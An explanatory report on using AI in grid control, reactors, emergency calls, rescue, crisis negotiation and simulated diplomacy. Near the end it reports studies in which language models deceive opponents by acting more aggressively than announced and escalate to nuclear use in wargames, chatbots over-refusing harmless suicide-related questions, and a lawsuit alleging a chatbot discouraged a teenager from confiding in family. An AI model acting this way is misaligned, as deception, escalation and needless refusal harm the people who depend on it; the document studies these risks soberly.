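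Suppose three identical power lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share a load of 240, so each carries 80. If a storm brings one down, the other two will carry 120 each. If operators don't reduce the load in time, automatic protection will disconnect one of them, the last line will be left with all 240, and the area will lose power. Operators therefore have to act before anything fails, as air traffic controllers do to keep aircraft separated. They follow a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, so the three lines may carry only 200 megawatts between them.

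Switching is a cheap way to relieve an overloaded line, but it offers too many options for a person to compare. A substation with two busbars (the conductors that join its circuits) can split ten circuits between them in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Two such substations have 262,144 combinations, and a national grid has thousands of substations.

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised contests called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Each entry controls a simulated grid and can act every five minutes while demand, wind and sunshine change. In one track of the 2020 contest, an opponent also disconnected lines without warning. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks. Its program used a neural network to propose a short list of actions, then simulated the effect of each before choosing one.

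The winner kept the grid running through many, but not all, of the situations in which doing nothing would have caused a blackout. It scored under 60 out of 100 in the track with the opponent and under 30 in the other track, which used a larger grid and varied the share of renewable power. In 2021 RTE also began scoring entries on whether they warned a human operator before they lost control. Such warnings matter in any system with a human fallback, because an operator who learns of the problem only when the power fails can't do much.

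These contests are good evidence that AI can find useful switching actions that people would miss, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in control rooms, because the simulated data was tidier than what operators get and the tests mostly involved overloaded lines. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, for example, happened mainly because voltage rose out of control. Some of the steps operators had taken to calm oscillations in the grid also pushed the voltage up. A program trained only to prevent overloads would not have learned to weigh the risk of oscillations against the risk of high voltage.

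European grid companies are now trying to bring this work closer to practice. RTE and its Dutch counterpart TenneT belong to AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that began in 2023 and also covers railways and air traffic control. It studies AI that advises operators, AI that learns alongside them, and full autonomy. TenneT has also developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests switching actions to relieve congestion expected the next day, which operators can accept or reject.

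Automation that acts without human approval is already normal on the grid, though little of it is machine learning. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and other controllers adjust power stations every few seconds to match demand. RTE, the French grid operator, has installed local controllers that use optimisation to relieve overloads in a small area, for example by reducing the output of wind farms. Each controller can take only a limited set of actions within its area, as people who favour full automation within fixed limits would recommend. People still make the decisions that affect the whole grid, such as how to restore it after a blackout.

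### Reactors

Nuclear plants already rely on machines in the most urgent situations. If pressure, temperature or power leaves its permitted range, a conventional protection system inserts the control rods within seconds, without waiting for an operator. German practice also required safety systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operators' help. The designers of the AP1000, an American reactor, extended that period to 72 hours.

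At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and cut the flow. About half of the core melted. A rule against overriding the pumps would have prevented the worst of the damage.

A reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces roughly 200 just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then destroyed most of the power supplies for cooling. With the control room dark, workers connected car batteries to the instruments to find out how much water was left. None of their procedures covered the situation, and they could not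 save three of the cores.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows only people licensed as operators to manipulate a power reactor's controls, and requires one to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In its AI plan for 2023 to 2027, the NRC describes uses ranging from AI that offers insights to machines that make decisions without human intervention. A company would still need new rules or an exemption to run a power reactor without human intervention.

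American nuclear plants therefore make only modest use of AI. Diablo Canyon in California introduced a generative AI tool in late 2024 to help staff search its huge collection of technical documents. Other plants have used machine learning to sort fault reports, predict when equipment will need maintenance, and plan fuel use. These tools can save many hours of work, but none of them controls a reactor.

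Experiments have gone much further. In the 1980s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let a computer adjust the power of the university's research reactor. Their program allowed power to rise only while the control rods could still halt the rise in time, which is the idea behind runtime assurance. More recently, researchers at Chosun University in South Korea trained a neural network to raise a simulated plant from 2% to full power. The network made the continuous adjustments, while written rules handled steps such as starting pumps.

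Learned controllers have also worked on real fusion machines. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory reported that a neural network had controlled the magnets that hold superheated gas in place, sending new commands 10,000 times a second, which no human could do. But when a fusion experiment of this kind goes wrong, the gas cools and the attempt ends, whereas a mistake in a fission plant can leave operators unable to cool the core.

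Fairly simple machines have regulated power in normal conditions for decades. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure from instruments that may be wrong remains unsolved. Simulators can test this only for failures that someone has thought to include, and real accidents are too rare to provide much data.

### Skill, proof or permission

The main obstacle to automating a whole sector of airspace is still that AI lacks the skill. In the published tests, the programs that planned traffic couldn't talk, and the language models had no view of the traffic. Combining the two is an engineering task that may not take long at the current pace of AI progress. The combined system would then need a much harder exam than Hawk's, with emergencies and pilots who misunderstand instructions.

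For power grid switching, the larger problem is proving how a program will behave. A program that finds a better arrangement than the operator on most days is useful, but the operator also needs to know what it will do when two lines fail and a measurement is wrong. TenneT's approach of letting people choose among suggestions avoids the need to prove this first, but it limits the benefit because a person has to consider each suggestion.

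Regulatory permission matters most for reactors, and regulators do sometimes change what they require. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by the American company NuScale to have three operators run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. NuScale made its case largely by designing reactors that cool themselves without pumps, which leaves operators few urgent tasks, so it did not have to show that a computer could think like an operator. In contrast, the FAA approved the SMART software before the proof was in, and lawmakers were still asking for it two weeks after the software had reached every en route centre in the country.

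## AI in emergency calls, triage and search and rescue

Control room operators get most of their facts from instruments, but in a rescue the first facts usually come from a frightened person on the phone. Once the call-taker has sent help, crews search for the victims, decide whom to treat first, and treat them. Software already does a few of these jobs without a human operator listening, mainly during the emergency call, when the work consists of talking.

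### Repeat calls in New Orleans

A car crash in New Orleans typically brings 20 or more calls to 911, the city's 911 director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. If each took a minute, one crash would use up 20 minutes of call-takers' time while people with other emergencies waited. An automated system now takes some of these calls under strict rules, which come from the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026):

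1. Someone has already reported the crash, and the centre has notified responders.
2. Every call-taker is busy.
3. A new 911 call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.
4. The system asks whether the caller is reporting the accident at that location. Any answer except yes, in any language, returns the call to the queue for a person.
5. If the answer is yes, the system explains that 911 knows about the crash. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line for a person, and tells the others that they may hang up.

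Fox News reports that the software isn't a large language model and can't send responders, judge how urgent a call is or end a call.

This is full automation within fixed limits, on a very small scale. A caller whom the system misunderstands goes to the queue, where they would have been waiting anyway, and loses only a few seconds. A second crash 150 metres from the first would be more dangerous, because a passer-by might assume that 911 already knew about it, say yes and hang up. A human call-taker could make the same mistake, but might also ask what the cars looked like.

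The agency told Fox News that it had reviewed every call the system handled in its first three months and found no errors. Carbyne, which makes the system, counted more than 3,500 events in one 90-day period and says callers in distress got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner. Both have an interest in the system's success, and nobody independent appears to have checked their claims.

New Orleans almost certainly began using AI to answer some 911 calls in autumn 2023, nearly three years before the public row about it, although reports disagree about the date. In August 2026 the Shreveport Times ran a headline that presented the use of AI in place of human dispatchers as a new plan. In the story, *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers*, Tyler (2026) explained that emergencies would still go to a person. Fasold replied in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*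 that the Orleans Parish Communication District had used the tool for "the past two years". The agency's longer answer gives autumn 2023 as the start date, and its earlier announcement had planned the launch for the last quarter of that year (Orleans Parish Communication District, 2023).

### Ava on the non-emergency line

American emergency call centres also run non-emergency lines for noise complaints, badly parked cars and similar problems, and the same staff often answer both. Ava, a voice agent from the Seattle company Aurelian, now takes the non-emergency calls in several counties. It asks for the caller's name, address and problem, and passes a report to a dispatcher for review. If it detects a possible emergency, it transfers the call to a person.

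In Lake County, Indiana, Ava, an AI that takes non-emergency calls, had handled more than 35,000 calls "within just months", according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (October 2026). Lake County Emergency Communications answers more than 670,000 calls a year, so 35,000 calls is about 19 days' worth.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has put more than 200,000 calls through Ava since late 2024. The system went live on the day of a severe storm, and the non-emergency line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours, three times the normal number. Ava transferred 149 of them as possible emergencies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One came from a woman whose husband had a health condition and was stuck in a chair lift between floors.

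About 6% of the people who rang the non-emergency line in that storm may therefore have had an emergency. The system's safety depends mostly on how many other emergencies it missed, and neither county appears to have published that number. They could estimate it by having dispatchers listen to a random sample of the calls that Ava did not transfer. News reports give only easy examples. CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes a reporter in Wisconsin who mentioned chest pain while testing the system and was transferred. Police1 describes a similar case in Florida, where a caller reported a minor car accident and then mentioned chest pains. An emergency would be harder to detect if the caller complained about a neighbour's smoke alarm or had slurred speech.

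An AI system can also save less work than its call volume suggests. In Monterey County, California, an AI system took 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. In NTIA's *Improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*, the county's 911 director calls this a 30% improvement in efficiency. But the other 70% of callers presumably still needed a call-taker after talking to the system.

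More centres are adopting such systems. Salt Lake Valley's was due to start using one on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. A day earlier, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The 42% includes centres that are only considering AI as well as those where it answers the phone. Carey's article appeared on EMS1 and FireRescue1, news sites owned by Lexipol, which sells policies and training to emergency services. Respondents wanted AI to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers. They know the work well, but they have a stake in that prediction because it concerns their own jobs.

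### The cardiac arrest trial

AI can also listen while a person handles the call. The best-tested use is recognising cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for each minute the patient goes untreated, so a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can save a life by talking the caller through chest compressions. Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cases during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

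Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether alerts would help dispatchers. In Copenhagen, from September 2018 to December 2019, a machine-learning model followed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a program randomly assigned the call to a group in which the dispatcher saw an alert or one in which the system only recorded it. The researchers used a national registry to confirm which patients had had a cardiac arrest. After exclusions, 654 calls remained.

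Over all 169,049 calls that it processed, the model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The alerts made little difference to the dispatchers. They recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests in the group with alerts and 90.5% in the group without, a gap that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to do so, although the alerts came about 20 seconds earlier on average. In 22 cases the dispatcher never recognised the arrest despite the alert, perhaps because more than four in five alerts were false.

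The trial is weaker evidence against alerts than it seems. Blomberg and colleagues chose the number of calls needed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. But the trial included only cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the results puts the true effect between a drop of about two points and a gain of about seven. An improvement of three points would matter to patients, and a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

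A centre could instead automate this one decision and send a full cardiac arrest response at every alert. In the trial period, that would have caught 54 more arrests. It would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that is worthwhile might depend on how many ambulances the city has to spare. Someone would still have to coach the caller, and dispatchers gave compression instructions in fewer than two-thirds of the calls in either group. The model was also unavailable for a quarter of Copenhagen's calls during the trial. Dispatchers could carry on without it, but a centre that had replaced them would have needed another fallback.

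This trial is now old, and surprisingly little research has followed it. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, one of recognition and one of dispatch decisions, and neither showed a consistent improvement. Eleven studies developed new models, but none tested its model on independent data, such as data from another city. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, evaluated a stroke detection model on past calls rather than in a trial. Lee and colleagues left out preprints and conference papers, where the newest work often appears first. None of the recognition studies in their review used a language model as its main model, so we can learn little from them about what current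 systems could do.

### Sending fewer ambulances in Seattle

Seattle's fire department uses AI to identify callers who may not urgently need an ambulance. Software from the Danish company Corti has monitored live 911 medical calls there since December 2023, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). When it detects a minor problem, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse in a Texas call centre. Dispatchers can ignore the prompt without penalty.

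The software only assists dispatchers, but it seems to have had a large effect. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who also worked on the Danish trial, credited it with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with each other, but they did not.

A rise in transfers could mean that dispatchers are saving ambulances for people who need them, or that more sick people are waiting. The department has no figures on patients' outcomes to show which. Errors are also more dangerous than in Copenhagen, where a false alarm would have sent an ambulance on an unnecessary trip. In Seattle, a caller whom a dispatcher wrongly sends to the nurse line may wait hours. In 2022, before the prompts began, a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance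 after a transfer to the nurse line, and died without receiving care.

FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned the department of possible bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that nobody addressed the risk before the software went live. Experts now want the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. A person remained in charge of each decision, but the city did not check how thousands of prompts were affecting those decisions overall.

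### Callers who can't say what is wrong

Some people call for help while the person they fear is in the room. After the New Orleans story, one commenter asked what AI would do with a caller who pretends to order a pizza, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). A woman in Oregon, Ohio, did this in 2019 when she called 911 because a man was attacking her mother. The dispatcher first told her that she had the wrong number, but when she insisted, he understood and asked her yes-or-no questions.

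A current language model would probably recognise that a caller pretending to order pizza needs help, because so much has been written about the trick. A new code would be harder for both models and people to recognise. The New Orleans system is safe here because it doesn't have to understand the code. Neither a request for pizza nor silence counts as a yes, so the call goes back to the queue for a person. Britain has long used simple automation for silent calls. If a mobile caller to 999 doesn't speak, cough or tap when the operator asks, a recorded message tells them to press 55 to reach the police.

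AI has the most to offer when a dispatcher doesn't speak the caller's language. The dispatcher otherwise has to find a colleague who does or call an interpreter, a delay that Government Technology's *New Orleans embraces multilingual emergency dispatch* describes as potentially life-threatening. Software can start translating immediately. It tends to make more mistakes in languages for which developers have few recordings, but callers who speak those languages are also likely to wait longest for a human interpreter, so a rough translation right away may help them more than a good one five minutes later.

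Callers also mislead dispatchers without meaning to. A person in cardiac arrest often gasps for a while, and the caller reports that the patient is breathing. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists this gasping among the known obstacles, along with the caller's emotional state and poor dialogue. A good dispatcher calms the caller and asks what the breathing looks like. A language model could ask the same question, but a screaming caller might not cooperate with it as readily. Other callers lie, reporting shootings that never happened so that armed police will raid someone's home. An agent that accepted every report at face value would help them.

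A dispatch official in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, doubts that AI will ever take over listening for changes in a caller's voice and background noise, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin in What's Expected to Be an AI*. Newer voice models process sound as well as words, so that prediction is less certain than it was. Testing people and machines on the same silent, coded and panicked calls would settle the question. A high average score on ordinary calls would not be enough, because these harder calls are rare and their callers have the most to lose.

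### Compared with a caller on hold

These weaknesses matter less if the caller would otherwise get no answer. The New Orleans agency has struggled to fill its call-taker posts, and Fox News describes staff shortages as a problem across the 911 industry. In News 5 Cleveland's *Hundreds of calls in minutes Ava the AI has it covered*, an official in Summit County, Ohio, says that before Ava, some calls would have gone unanswered because staff couldn't physically reach the phone. Aurelian's co-founder says waits on non-emergency lines can reach 40 minutes, though he has a commercial interest in the claim.

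The comparison depends on what happens to the emergencies the AI misses. Suppose 157 callers in a storm have an emergency, and without AI each would wait 20 minutes on hold, for a total of about 52 hours. If the AI transfers 149 of them at once but misses the other eight, whose reports sit for three hours before a dispatcher reads them, the total falls to 24 hours. But those eight people are much worse off than they would have been on hold. Reviewing the reports faster would reduce this harm, as would letting callers reach a person at any point. Arlington County, Virginia, gives callers several chances to leave its automated system, according to *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*.

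The staff shortage argument also supports some designs better than others. New Orleans lets its software answer only when every call-taker is busy, so callers would otherwise have to wait. Ava answered a mock call from FOX 13 Seattle immediately, and a centre that uses it for every non-emergency call will sometimes use it when a dispatcher is free. That may still be sensible, since it keeps the dispatcher available for the next 911 call, but justifying it requires evidence that the AI does the job about as well as a person.

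A staff shortage can also result from a decision about pay. Kevin De Liban, who runs a non-profit for people on low incomes, warned in Beekman's article that cities with tight budgets would end up using AI agents to answer callers. Centres have so far denied any such plan. In Volusia County, Florida, the sheriff's office moved several dispatchers from non-emergency calls to emergency response, which cut overtime. If a council later removed those posts, the centre would have fewer people to take the calls that its software passes on.

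### Searching from the air

When nobody knows where a victim is, drones can cover ground faster than people on foot, and software can examine the pictures. In 2021, researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, reported that a drone had found 38 of 42 people hidden in forests during 17 field experiments. The drone combined heat images taken from many positions along its path, which blurred the leaves but left the person visible, and processed them all on board.

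A find rate of 90% on one flight doesn't mean that two flights would find 99% of people. The second flight will find people whom the first missed by chance, but both will miss someone lying under a rock ledge. This matters because searchers who believe an area is empty move on and may not return for days.

False alarms are a problem because nearly all of the pictures in a large search contain nobody. If software wrongly flags one photograph in 100, a search with 5,000 photographs will produce about 50 false alarms for one missing person. A rescuer can dismiss most of these in seconds by looking at the picture, but 50 would be unmanageable if someone had to climb to each spot. Software can therefore narrow a search that people then finish. In July 2025, Italian mountain rescuers found the body of a climber missing since the previous September after software picked out his red helmet in drone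 photographs.

One person can't steer several drones at once. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype with five language-model agents, which builds on earlier design work and tests with Danish and Spanish emergency services. If an operator asks for a search of the eastern tree line, a coordinating agent breaks the request into parts. A second agent finds the trees on a map and checks where the drones and rescuers are. A third chooses the drones and proposes their movements, which the operator previews and must approve. Conventional software then plans and flies the routes, and a fourth agent writes a summary. The fifth handles timed instructions, such as bringing every drone back at six o'clock.

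The language models here interpret the request but don't control the motors, and no drone moves until a person agrees. Merritt and colleagues found that rescuers wanted drones that could work without constant attention but also wanted to understand and override them. These wishes conflict as the fleet grows. If 20 drones each needed a new instruction every two minutes, the operator would have six seconds to approve each instruction. The operator could instead approve a plan for the whole fleet, but would then supervise the drones' movements rather than decide on them. The paper shows how people might direct a fleet, but it doesn't report how often the drones find people, so we can't tell from it whether the fleet would find more survivors.

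### Triage and treatment

After a bombing or a train crash, the first crews have to decide whom to treat first. Many American services use a method called START, which takes less than a minute per victim. Victims who can walk have to wait, and the rescuer checks the others' breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple command.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a contest called the Triage Challenge to see how much of the work of triage machines can do. In its first event, in 2024, teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disaster scenes to find casualties and report signs such as heavy bleeding, difficulty breathing and heart rate, using sensors that work from a distance. Such a robot could tell medics where to go first, or enter a building that might collapse. Before relying on it, medics would need to know how many people with severe bleeding it had marked as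 safe to leave, not just how it ranked in a contest.

Even the sorting in START involves touching people. If a victim isn't breathing, the rescuer tilts the head or lifts the jaw to open the airway, then checks again. A victim who starts to breathe is classed among the most urgent cases, and one who doesn't is classed as dead. Until someone opens the airway, neither victim's chest moves, so even a drone with a perfect sensor could not tell them apart.

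Treatment depends even more on manual work. Rescuers tighten tourniquets, cut people out of cars, shore up rubble before they crawl under it, and carry stretchers down stairs. Each wreck is different, and pulling on the wrong beam can kill the person beneath it. In Sweden, drones have delivered defibrillators before the ambulance arrived, but someone at the scene still had to bring the device to the patient and attach the pads.

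Physically powerful robots exist, but people usually control them. When Notre-Dame burned in April 2019, the Paris fire brigade judged the nave too dangerous for its crews and sent in Colossus, a tracked robot with a water cannon. Firefighters steered it by remote control, and it made none of the decisions. The software in New Orleans, by contrast, has no body but selects, within narrow limits, what a caller hears next.

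## AI in crisis negotiation and diplomacy

A 911 caller and a call-taker nearly always want the same outcome, but a crisis negotiator may be talking to someone who wants the police to leave and who could kill a hostage if the conversation goes badly. Simon Wells, an experienced negotiator, gives the example of an upset father who has barricaded himself and his daughter in the family home and threatens to kill them both. The negotiator tries to get him to accept help, or at least to end the threat to their lives.

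### The stairway model

The FBI's negotiators describe this work as a staircase of five steps, and British trainers use the model too. Two of the steps sound alike, but Time's *How does hostage negotiation get people to change their minds?* explains the difference: empathy is what the negotiator feels, and rapport begins when the other person feels it back. In the father's case, the steps might look like this:

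| Step | What the negotiator does | What the father has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | Asks open questions, repeats his key words, names his emotions | Someone is following what he says |
| Empathy | Works out how he sees the situation and tells him so | The negotiator understands him |
| Rapport | Stays calm and consistent, keeps small promises | The negotiator means him well |
| Influence | Suggests a way out | The police will do what the negotiator says they will |
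| Change of behaviour | Talks him through coming out | Nobody will shoot when he opens the door |

Negotiators writing for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, dispute the standard account, in which each step has to succeed before the next can begin. In decades of hostage, terrorist and suicide negotiations, they have seen chances to influence someone before the earlier steps were complete. A program that always took one step at a time could miss such a chance.

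Negotiators don't need authority to listen to the father, but they do need it to influence him, because he has to believe that the police will do what the negotiator says they will. Police forces usually keep the negotiator and the commander separate, so that the negotiator can truthfully say that a demand has to go to someone else, which also gains time. The father therefore doesn't need to believe that the negotiator is in charge, only that the negotiator speaks for the commander. It is less clear whether he also needs to believe that the negotiator is human.

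### The MIT competition

AI negotiates best where the stakes are commercial. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the final round, every agent met every other twice in each exercise. They bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and over rental and employment contracts, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

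The researchers used a language model to score each agent's instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and pushing for one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents earned more points than less dominant ones in those negotiations, but failed to reach a deal more often.

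An agent's average score depends on both how often it closes deals and how many points it earns from each. An agent that closes 90% of its deals at 50 points each averages 45 points per negotiation, while a tougher one that closes 70% at 60 points averages 42. The case for warmth is even stronger in a siege, where people can die if negotiations fail.

However, the result is a correlation, and the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The stakes also differ, since the father might be ready to die and an agent that failed to buy a chair lost only points.

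MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, the value of each issue and when to walk away before each of nearly 400 negotiations, more than a person could realistically prepare for so thoroughly. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics, did poorly because other agents kept walking away.

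### Language models as strategists

Models also do well against people in business exercises. *PieArena* (2026) reports that a leading model matched or beat trained business students on cases from MBA courses. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 agents on price negotiations and found that the leading models nearly always closed the deal. They differed in how much they gained from it, how well they used clues about the other side, and whether they followed their instructions, so a model can reach agreement often and still bargain poorly.

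Some weaknesses are shrinking. In supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models gained more value and more reliably avoided contracts worse for them than no deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found that models still lacked strategic depth, but better prompts and further training substantially improved their bargaining.

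AI models can also fail to reach agreement when several negotiate together. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents bargain for up to 15 turns over new regulations, such as rules on who should lose electricity first in a shortage. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. An authority would decide anything left unresolved. Without a structured notebook, the agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs.

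Turning on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, did not change this. With it on, GPT-5.2 made only counter-proposals. DeepSeek's model looked much more like a human negotiator and softened its position in 93% of the electricity runs, but it never reached a deal. Andric's explanation is that a counter-proposal is defensible on any single turn, but time runs out if everyone keeps making them.

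Holding out could have been sensible, since the agents faced no penalty if the authority decided. But simple scripted programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of the same game. The language models also reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs once they had to keep notes on concessions and open issues. A ready-made summary did not help. In the United States, real negotiations of this kind between regulators and interested parties reach full consensus about a third of the time, so the agents agreed too rarely without the notes and, for the most part, too often with them.

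Andric tested whether models can stand in for people in simulations, not whether they negotiate well, and stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study. The pattern still matters for sieges, where an authority also takes over when talks fail, by sending in armed officers. A machine could send the father one reasonable message after another without getting any closer to the daughter's release, and reading a sample of its messages would not reveal the problem.

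### Playing the person in crisis

In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) built a police training simulator in which a language model plays the civilian and the officer practises calming them down. Actors are expensive and scripted videos can branch in only a few ways, while a model can respond to whatever the officer says.

The researchers started with about 5,000 videos of police encounters from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook and kept 1,500, which lasted 18 minutes on average. An earlier prototype had taken more than four seconds to reply, so they used the transcripts to train small models that could run on a portable headset. One small model imitated civilians better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger general-purpose model.

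In the main test, the model saw what the real officer had said at each turn and produced the civilian's next reply. The officer's words were fixed, so the test doesn't show how a conversation would develop if the model said something new. It also doesn't show that officers who train this way handle real encounters better. Videos that people post online are probably more dramatic than ordinary police work and could teach officers to expect the worst.

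The Trevor Project, an American charity for LGBTQ young people, introduced a similar simulator in 2021. A language model plays a depressed teenager called Riley, and volunteers practise with it before they talk to anyone in danger. A good simulator is weak evidence that the same technology could do the negotiator's job. If Riley says something implausible, the volunteer loses a few minutes, but the same mistake by a machine acting as the negotiator could lead to the death of the father or his daughter. Hasan and colleagues allow others to use models trained on their data only in educational simulations.

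### Chatbots and suicidal people

Suicidal people already talk to chatbots in large numbers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The American crisis line 988 receives several hundred thousand calls, texts and chats a month. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT has users all over the world and not all of these conversations were emergencies.

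The best-known trial of a chatbot for mental health tested Therabot, a system from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among people who used it, a much larger improvement than in a group on a waiting list. But the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff also read the messages, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial therefore showed that a supervised chatbot could treat symptoms over several weeks, but didn't test whether it could talk someone out of an imminent suicide attempt.

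In 2025, RAND researchers tested how general chatbots handle questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians ranked 30 questions by risk, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. In the next category down, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Refusing can also be risky, because someone who gets no answer may stop asking for help, and Gemini avoided even some harmless factual questions.

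Testing chatbots with single questions also misses what may be the greater danger, which builds up over long conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is a serious weakness in a negotiator, who has to stay consistent through a siege that can last for hours.

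Some people who would never call a crisis line confide in a chatbot, and they might otherwise tell no one. This is a good reason to make chatbots safer and quicker to bring in a person. It is a weaker reason to replace crisis line staff, because their callers have already chosen to talk to a human.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested language models in conflicts between countries, where nuclear weapons can put far more lives at risk than a hostage-taker can. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The model that behaved worst was the only one without further training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

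In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

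At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other country in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear attacks or threats by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

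Crisis negotiators spend much of their effort on removing deadlines, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had one. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But the result suggests that a model's behavior under one kind of pressure is a poor guide to its behavior under another.

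The models also deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low. In the middle range of escalation, where the choices turned nuclear, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne designed the game to allow bluffing, so the results show that the models could deceive, but not that they would if told to be honest.

### Whether games without stakes say anything

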